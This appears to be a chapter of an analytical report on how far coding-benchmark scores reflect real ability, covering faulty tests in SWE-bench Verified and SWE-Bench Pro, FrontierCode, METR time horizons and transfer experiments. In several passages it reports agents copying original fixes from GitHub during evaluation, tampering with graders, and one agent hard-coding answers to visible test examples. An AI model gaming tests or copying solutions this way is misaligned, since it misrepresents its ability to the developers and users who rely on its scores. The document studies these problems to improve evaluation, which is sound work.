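The experiments on transfer and harnesses all treat a benchmark score as a count of correct solutions. But tests fail some correct code and pass some wrong code, and an agent may already know the answer or look it up during the evaluation. Faulty tests also spoil training tasks, as the Arctic-SWE audit showed, but in a benchmark they directly distort the scores that developers publish. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 give a rough idea of the size of this error.

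### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

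The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 hard tasks that the engineers reviewed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which overstates the problem more than threefold. The engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those reliably, few of them can have tests that are too strict to pass, but some may have tests that are too loose.

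In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details of the original fix. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the same function, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one. Another 5.1% have other faults.

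If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Some models now score above 90%, so they fail fewer than 50 tasks and must pass at least 33 of the flawed ones.

OpenAI thinks that models pass some of these tasks because they saw the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might also know this, so it is hard to separate expertise from contamination.

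To look for clearer cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from inside one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited another fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so a further check looked for cases where it had revealed too much. The audit is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how many points that was worth, because OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it in an ordinary attempt.

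Older work found larger effects on simpler tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison on two sets of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%.

Familiarity with a codebase can also help a model that can't recite anything. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that agents took 18% to 43% more actions to answer questions about codebases after researchers removed familiar cues, and the quality of their answers fell by up to 4.64 points. This loss is modest, and part of it probably occurs because codebases are harder to read without those cues.

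### Errors in both directions

OpenAI looked at tasks that its model often failed, so its review was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

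*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured the opposite error, in which tests reject correct fixes. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and the tests counted as too strict if both models predicted that a reasonable correct fix would fail. This method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. One of the two models then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests now passed. If all of these patches are correct, the agents' scores should be 6.6 to 12 points higher.

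Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, because a loosened test may let wrong code through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, mostly on five tasks. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* could have the opposite problem and reject some correct code. Together, the two experiments suggest errors of around ten points or more in each direction, which partly cancel out in the total. The total is therefore less wrong than either error alone would make it, but it still gives credit to the wrong patches.

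Answers can also leak through the issue itself, for example when a maintainer's comment describes the fix or links to it. An earlier training cutoff can't prevent this kind of leak, because the answer is in the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 review of one agent's successes on SWE-bench with a single model. The review found such leaks in 32.67% of the successes and weak tests in 31.08%.

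### SWE-Bench Pro and its four faults

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less likely to appear in training data. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects whose licences make companies less likely to train on their code, and the best models initially scored about 23%, when they were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's own tests had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but the cases were fewer and milder, and no model could produce a complete fix word for word.

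OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

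The faults fall into four types.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the prompt never states | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests check and that a solver could not reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers it |
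| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the request, so an incomplete fix passes | Raises it |

In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent has to turn table-of-contents entries into text. The prompt's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

A model that has seen the original code may write two spaces anyway. Faulty tests that hold back an honest solver can therefore help a model that knows the answer, and a benchmark with many strict tests rewards earlier exposure to the code more than one with fair tests would.

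Other reviewers found many faults, though they counted different things. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public tasks for overly strict tests alone. One independent reviewer, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable as written. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but 223 of those needed only a change to their grading files, which may not have affected any result.

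Most of the faults Dan and colleagues found make correct solutions fail. Unstated requirements, contradictions and defects in the grading setup account for 403 of the 480 tasks. Weak tests and instructions that give away the solution account for 56.

### What an 80.3% score must contain

A score of 80.3% looks suspiciously high if about a third of the tasks are broken and most of the faults make tasks harder.

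The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound. A model that solved only those tasks could score at most 65.9%, so by their count at least 14.4 points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks, or about 105 of the 249 broken tasks.

Weak tests are the easiest explanation, because they pass incomplete solutions. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the model passed all of these, weak tests would account for 9.4 points, leaving 5.0 for tasks with strict tests or bad prompts. The agents' lower count gives smaller numbers but the same pattern.

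| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Least that broken tasks contribute to a score of 80.3% | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Most that weak tests could contribute | 4.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Left to explain | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

The engineers often chose several labels, so low coverage might also be a secondary fault in other tasks. The limit of 9.4 points may therefore be slightly too low.

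To get five points from the 180 or so tasks that are broken in some other way, the model must pass about 36 of them, or 20%. But this assumes that it solves every sound task. If it solves 90% of sound tasks, those tasks contribute 59.3 points and broken tasks contribute 21.0. Even if it passes every task with weak tests, it must then pass 47% of the remaining broken tasks.

A pass rate of 20% is easy to explain without a leak. If a test accepts only one of two equally natural choices, a model will pick the right one about half the time. Models can also infer a good deal from the surrounding code. OpenAI's agents read the repositories partly to separate real gaps in the prompt from details that the code would settle, but even when the code doesn't settle a detail, the choice the test requires may still be the most likely one. Aggarwal and Hu found four SWE-bench Verified tasks that their judges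 flagged because the tests require things like a fixed order or an exact error message, but that nearly all the top agents passed. Human annotators had seen no problem with those tests, and the agents had evidently made the same choices as the original programmer.

A pass rate of 47% is harder to explain this way, since the top agents managed only 31% on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged in SWE-bench Verified. A newer model might be better at inferring conventions, might have learned to guess them from overly strict tests in training, or might remember the answers. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI, in announcing GPT-5.5, put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to say that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7.

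Aggarwal and Hu suggest distinguishing inference from recall by giving a model the issue text and asking it to supply the missing details, once with the repository and once without. If the model gets an arbitrary name right without seeing the code, it is probably remembering the name.

### Looking up the answer during the test

Agents can look up a fix online instead of remembering it, as some did in Liu and Han's early runs. Stronger models seem to do this more. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the data in *SWE Atlas*, a set of coding benchmarks built partly from the same projects as SWE-Bench Pro, because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the original fixes.

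The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June because some models copied the solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other parts of the ranking. After the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 overall and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Copying can't explain the whole change, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the change shows how much one compromised test can distort a ranking.

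Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. So the model could have solved about two-thirds of these tasks without copying, and copying was often just the quickest way. Some of the 114 probably had faulty tests that an honest solver would be unlikely to pass.

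Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. When its developers closed off leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If they ran all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 percentage points.

Agents sometimes earn credit by tampering with the grader instead of doing the task, and benchmark maintainers now also check for this. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* assigns zero to any attempt caught tampering with the grader or obtaining the published solution. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its credit. The checks rely partly on a language model reading the transcript, so they may miss some cases.

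### Repairs that raised scores

The clearest way to measure the effect of faulty tests is to fix them and score the same agents again. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team did this in May, fixing 28 of the 89 tasks in its benchmark of command-line jobs. Nine tasks relied on internet files or services that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests required Spark SQL.

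Most agents scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, with no change to the model. At least one agent has now solved each task, including those that none had solved before. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). So these faults lowered most scores without favouring particular agents much. Rankings are less reliable where agents' scores are close. When Aggarwal and Hu counted the patches that passed the loosened tests, 28 of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified changed rank.

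Repair also raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues' repaired version has 642 tasks and blocks internet access. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. If leaks and loose tests had been the main reason for high scores on the original, closing the leaks and removing most of the loosely tested tasks should have lowered scores.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The repaired instructions state requirements that solvers previously had to guess, which makes the tasks easier, and the models are newer than those behind the 80.3% score. The tasks had also been public for about a year, and cutting off the internet doesn't stop models from recalling any solutions they saw in training. Scale AI created the original benchmark and has an interest in showing that it is still useful. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that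 frontier models can't do these tasks.

### Visible examples and hidden cases

A test without faults or leaks can still mislead if the solver can see it and tune its work to it. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents. In the building tasks, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases, which it can use to test its work as it goes. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases.

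In 11 of these runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development, but these products averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written the answers to its two examples into the program. But the hidden cases are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a low score is partly due to work the agent never did.

The improvement tasks give a fairer comparison, because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The coding agents raised the visible score by an average of 13.1 points and the hidden score by 1.8, so only about a seventh of the gain carried over. Part of the difference is luck, because the researchers kept whichever version did best on the visible cases, and some versions do well on those by chance. Overfitting also contributed. On PinchBench, one agent wrote special instructions for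 the task categories it could see and picked among them by keyword. Its visible score rose by 59.4 points and its hidden score fell by 15.1.

Developers run the same risk when they use public benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, as Snowflake's researchers did when they picked a checkpoint using SWE-bench Verified tasks. The effect is probably much smaller for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks than for a handful of examples, but it could still account for a few points, even without leaked answers or faulty tests.

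### How much of the rise faults can explain

A benchmark's faults are the same for every model, so they can't by themselves make scores rise from one model to the next. Weak tests help a later model more than an earlier one only if the later model writes patches good enough to pass them. Overly strict tests lower both models' scores until a model gets better at guessing what they require or has seen the answer.

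On SWE-Bench Pro, broken tasks make up 34.1% of the benchmark by the higher of OpenAI's counts. They could account for at most 34.1 points of the 57-point rise, if the first model had solved none of them and the latest had solved them all. The remaining 22.9 points would then come from sound tasks. If the first model instead solved 23.3% of both kinds and the latest solves 90% of the sound ones, sound tasks would account for about 44 points of the rise and broken ones for about 13.

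Looking up answers can inflate scores on sound tasks too. Subtracting the larger of the two measured losses, about 23 points, from the latest score and nothing from the first would still leave a rise of about 34 points. This is only a rough check, because the model in that experiment may not be the one that scored 80.3%. The points from lookup and the points from broken tasks can't simply be added together, because copying helps most on tasks a solver is unlikely to pass honestly. The inflated share looks smaller still on SWE-bench Verified. If stronger tests rejected a fifth of the solutions behind a 90% score, 72% would be left, compared with about 2% for the best model of 2023 on the original benchmark.

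Faulty tests and leaked answers together probably explain a minority of the rise in scores since 2023, but they could explain most of a small recent gain. For example, the increase in the best SWE-bench Verified score from 74.9% to 80.9% amounted to 30 tasks, and at least 82 of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

It is harder to put a limit on how many points memorized answers add, because no one has measured their effect. Researchers usually avoid the problem by writing new tasks. For existing benchmarks, they could at least rescore every model on the sound tasks alone. According to Ganhotra, outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's audits because OpenAI has published its findings but not the label for each task.

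## Whether scores predict long tasks and acceptable work

Even with sound tests and no leaked answers, a benchmark such as SWE-bench checks only whether a change passes its tests, and most of its tasks are short. Programmers also have to read, maintain and build on new code, and some jobs take weeks. A model trained on short tasks with automatic tests gets little practice at this, so if its skill is limited to what it was trained on, it should do worse on such work.

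### What maintainers would merge

In a study METR published in March 2026, four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written them, and said whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project) or ask for revisions.

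A rejection doesn't always mean bad code, because maintainers differ in taste. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore corrected each model's result:

corrected merge rate = share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the model's change ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its corrected rate is 50%. On average, the corrected rate was 24 points below the SWE-bench score and the uncorrected rate was 35 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23% before the correction and 33% after it. METR reports that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged. On these averages, the share is about 40% with the correction and 60% without it.

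The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. It also rests on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the corrected merge rate between 28% and 42%, still well below 58%.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Many of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one comment each, such as a request to use an existing function.

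The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly fix the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this area. So models with similar SWE-bench scores can differ a good deal in how acceptable their code is.

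If developers were mainly teaching models to pass tests, merge rates should rise more slowly than scores. In METR's study, merge rates rose more slowly by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence of a gap between scores and merge rates, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

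### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

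For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing one would stop the merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so meeting 70% of the total weight scores 0.7.

Some of the checks cover things that ordinary tests miss. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. It can limit which files a change touches and how many lines it adds. A language model reviews style and readability against the maintainer's instructions. For open-ended tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name, as happens with some of SWE-bench's tests.

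One task asks for a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but a later change to where the helper prints could send the lines of one warning to different places. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection. Another maintainer might have accepted it, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's shortfall comes from strict grading.

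When Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Claude Fable 5 soon more than doubled the score on the hardest tasks. The table compares models' scores on those tasks with the SWE-Bench Pro scores that The Decoder reported for the same models.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
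| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode rank the four models in the same order. In log-odds, the gap between each model and the next on FrontierCode is 1.6 to 1.8 times the gap on SWE-Bench Pro, so the relationship is close to a straight line. Despite its faulty tests, SWE-Bench Pro was a good guide to which of these models would write acceptable code more often, though not to how often they would do so. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the same pattern would appear in Burnham's contingent world.

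Cognition has revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. Epoch AI lists the versions separately, and the 49.1% is not comparable with Fable 5's 29.3%.

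### Whether developers will train for it

Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, so developers can't train on them directly. But any model maker can run the evaluation and could use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Developers can also commission similar tasks. At $20,000 each, the highest price Barber and Denain heard for a software task, 1,000 of them would cost $20 million. The grader could serve as an RL reward with few changes, so Karpathy's argument that every benchmark can become a training target applies here too.

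Cognition also trains its own coding models, as its *Research* page describes, and Devin is one of the harnesses on the leaderboard. Cognition therefore gains if buyers judge coding agents by its benchmark, and it is especially well placed to train models for it.

Training for FrontierCode might do less harm than training for SWE-bench. A model that learned to keep its changes small, write tests that detect the bug and follow a project's conventions would be more useful in almost any repository. The risk of harm is greatest in the criteria that a language model grades, because a model could learn to write code that gets high grades from the AI reviewer but that maintainers dislike.

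In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti of Cognition says that his team suspected a bug when Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. The team then used the model in its own work and found that the score matched its experience. Both companies have an interest in that account, and an impression from daily use is weaker evidence than a blind review like METR's.

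### Code that an agent has to extend

Once a change is merged, later work has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents do when they have to keep extending their own code. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. At each stage the agent gets the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it later.

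None of the 15 models completed a problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages. This measure is harsh because each stage repeats all earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause failure at every later stage. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Counting only tests of explicitly requested features, it passed 66.8%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed, using what they call structural erosion:

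mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch. Suppose a program has ten functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines each, and one with complexity 25 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has 250, so erosion is 250 ÷ 410, or 61%.

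Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a helper. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. It rose in 53% of the projects' histories, and much more slowly than in the agents' runs. Comparing the speeds is unfair to the agents, since each stage adds a whole feature while a human commit may change only a few lines.

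A prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered erosion by 34% to 58% in three GPT models, but it also lowered the strict pass rate by an average of 2.4 points. So the models can write cleaner code than they do by default, which supports METR's caution about its own results. Quality still got worse over the course of a problem in two of the three models.

Training may explain why models leave messy code by default. An ordinary RL task ends once the grader has run the tests, so the model isn't penalized for the mess. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, developers could fix much of the problem by training models on sequences of tasks in which they have to build on their own earlier code.

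### Rebuilding whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested design on a larger scale. As in the second MindForge pipeline, the agent has to rebuild a compiled program without seeing its source code. ProgramBench gives it six hours. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Another agent made the tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording what the program did. The median program has 770 tests. Because the tests check only behaviour, the agent may choose any language and design.

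In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests for any program. All-or-nothing grading is strict with so many tests, since a replacement with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. But most attempts fell well short of passing every test. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the nine, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The models also tended to put everything into one file with long functions, much as the agents in SlopCodeBench did.

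Yang and colleagues note that their method can also generate training tasks, as MindForge's does. Vetto, a data vendor, recommends using the 50 such tasks in its *ProgramBench Vetted* for RL, because hundreds of tests can reward partial progress on a long job. A later rise in ProgramBench scores may therefore reflect practice at rebuilding programs.

Other benchmarks of long work also tend to use tasks with an exact check. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, agents reimplement 25 programs and must match the original output exactly. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each, including rewriting the version-control program git in another language. Evaluators, like trainers, need a way to check results, so there is little evidence about how agents perform on long tasks that lack one.

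### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, which Ho and colleagues used to test Epoch AI's index, measures the length of task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

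chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

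In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The recent measurements are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it said when it released the current set that few were left for the latest models (METR, 2026). In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

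METR also warns that its tasks are more self-contained than most paid work and have clearer criteria, which a program can check. The people who set the times had no prior knowledge of the project, so an 8-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in 8 hours, and an experienced colleague might need far less. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

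### Large rewrites

Some companies have reported much longer jobs in production software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of that work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout Stripe's 50 million lines of Ruby in a day, and that the work would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

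These are good evidence against a very narrow view of trained-in skill. A model that could only make 33-line repairs would not be able to keep half a million lines consistent. But a rewrite is unusually well specified for its size. The old program determines most of what the new one should do, and Bun's existing test suite could check the work along the way. Bun's programmers had already made the main design decisions. The agents in ProgramBench had neither the source code nor the tests, and no engineer supervised them.

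The companies that tell these stories chose which ones to tell, and they are less likely to write about failed rewrites. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem with a small experiment. It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. So the model with the higher benchmark scores also made people faster at research engineering, though on a task whose result can be measured by timing the script.

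### Faster progress at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure and adds that the data included unreleased models.

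METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though with much uncertainty. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models.

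Infobae also reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Both objections to Epoch AI's index apply to the factor of 1.9 as well. Developers can train towards the index's benchmarks, and a point may not represent the same improvement at every level. METR's finding is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's models are making accelerating progress on easily checked tasks than that their general capability is accelerating.

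### Whether RL stops at well-specified tasks

METR has begun to test work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, links these results to the difficulty of applying RL when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

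This fits the view that scores mostly reflect what developers trained, but "well-specified" can describe the request or the grader, and a vague request can have a precise grader. FrontierCode's prompts leave out much of what the maintainer wants, yet its criteria still give a definite score. A developer can use tasks like these to train a model to work out unstated requirements. So what RL can teach directly is probably limited by the effort needed to build a trustworthy grader, rather than by the clarity of the request. Code quality used to be beyond that limit, but maintainers and AI reviewers have now made part of it gradable, with 40 hours of expert work per task.

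A useful new evaluation or a good research direction is much harder to grade, because the answer may take months to appear and experts disagree about it. If models improve at such work, a large part of the improvement must come from transfer. We can't tell from low scores in November 2026 whether that is happening, since a model can be far behind people and still be catching up quickly. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains outside software, which is encouraging for the view that the capability is general, but developers may have trained for those domains too. Repeating the evaluation-design task with each new model would be more informative, as long as developers don't start paying METR's researchers to grade it for training.

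## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Outsiders can only guess why a model's score rose. A developer can test the cause directly because it controls what its models train on. It can train two copies of a model, changing only the environments, and compare them on a kind of work that neither was trained on.

### Leaving out a whole family

The basic experiment leaves one family of environments out of training, where a family is all the environments that involve the same kind of work. Suppose a developer has six families: bug repair, new features, command-line jobs, spreadsheets, web browsing and customer service. To test transfer to command-line jobs, the developer would take these steps.

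1. Start from a checkpoint that has had no RL on command-line jobs.
2. Train one copy on the other five families.
3. Give a second copy only brief practice in calling tools and finishing tasks. Without this, the comparison would credit the five families with teaching basic habits that any training would teach.
4. Train a third copy on all six families.
5. Test all three on new command-line jobs, with the same harness and number of attempts.

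The first copy would score close to the third if the gains came from general capability, and close to the second if they came from trained-in skill. If, for example, the second copy scored 30%, the first 42% and the third 50%, training on the other five families would account for 12 of the 20 points that full training adds. The developer would then repeat the experiment, omitting each family in turn.

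*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* is the closest published experiment, but it does the reverse, training a model on one environment and testing it on the others. Across five text environments, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score in the environment it trained on by 15 to 65 points, and its scores in the other four by an average of 3.4 points. A model trained on four environments at once might well improve more on the fifth. The effect also varied widely between environments. Training on question answering with a search engine raised the model's score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both need good search queries, but lowered its score on household chores from 26.6% to 16.8%.

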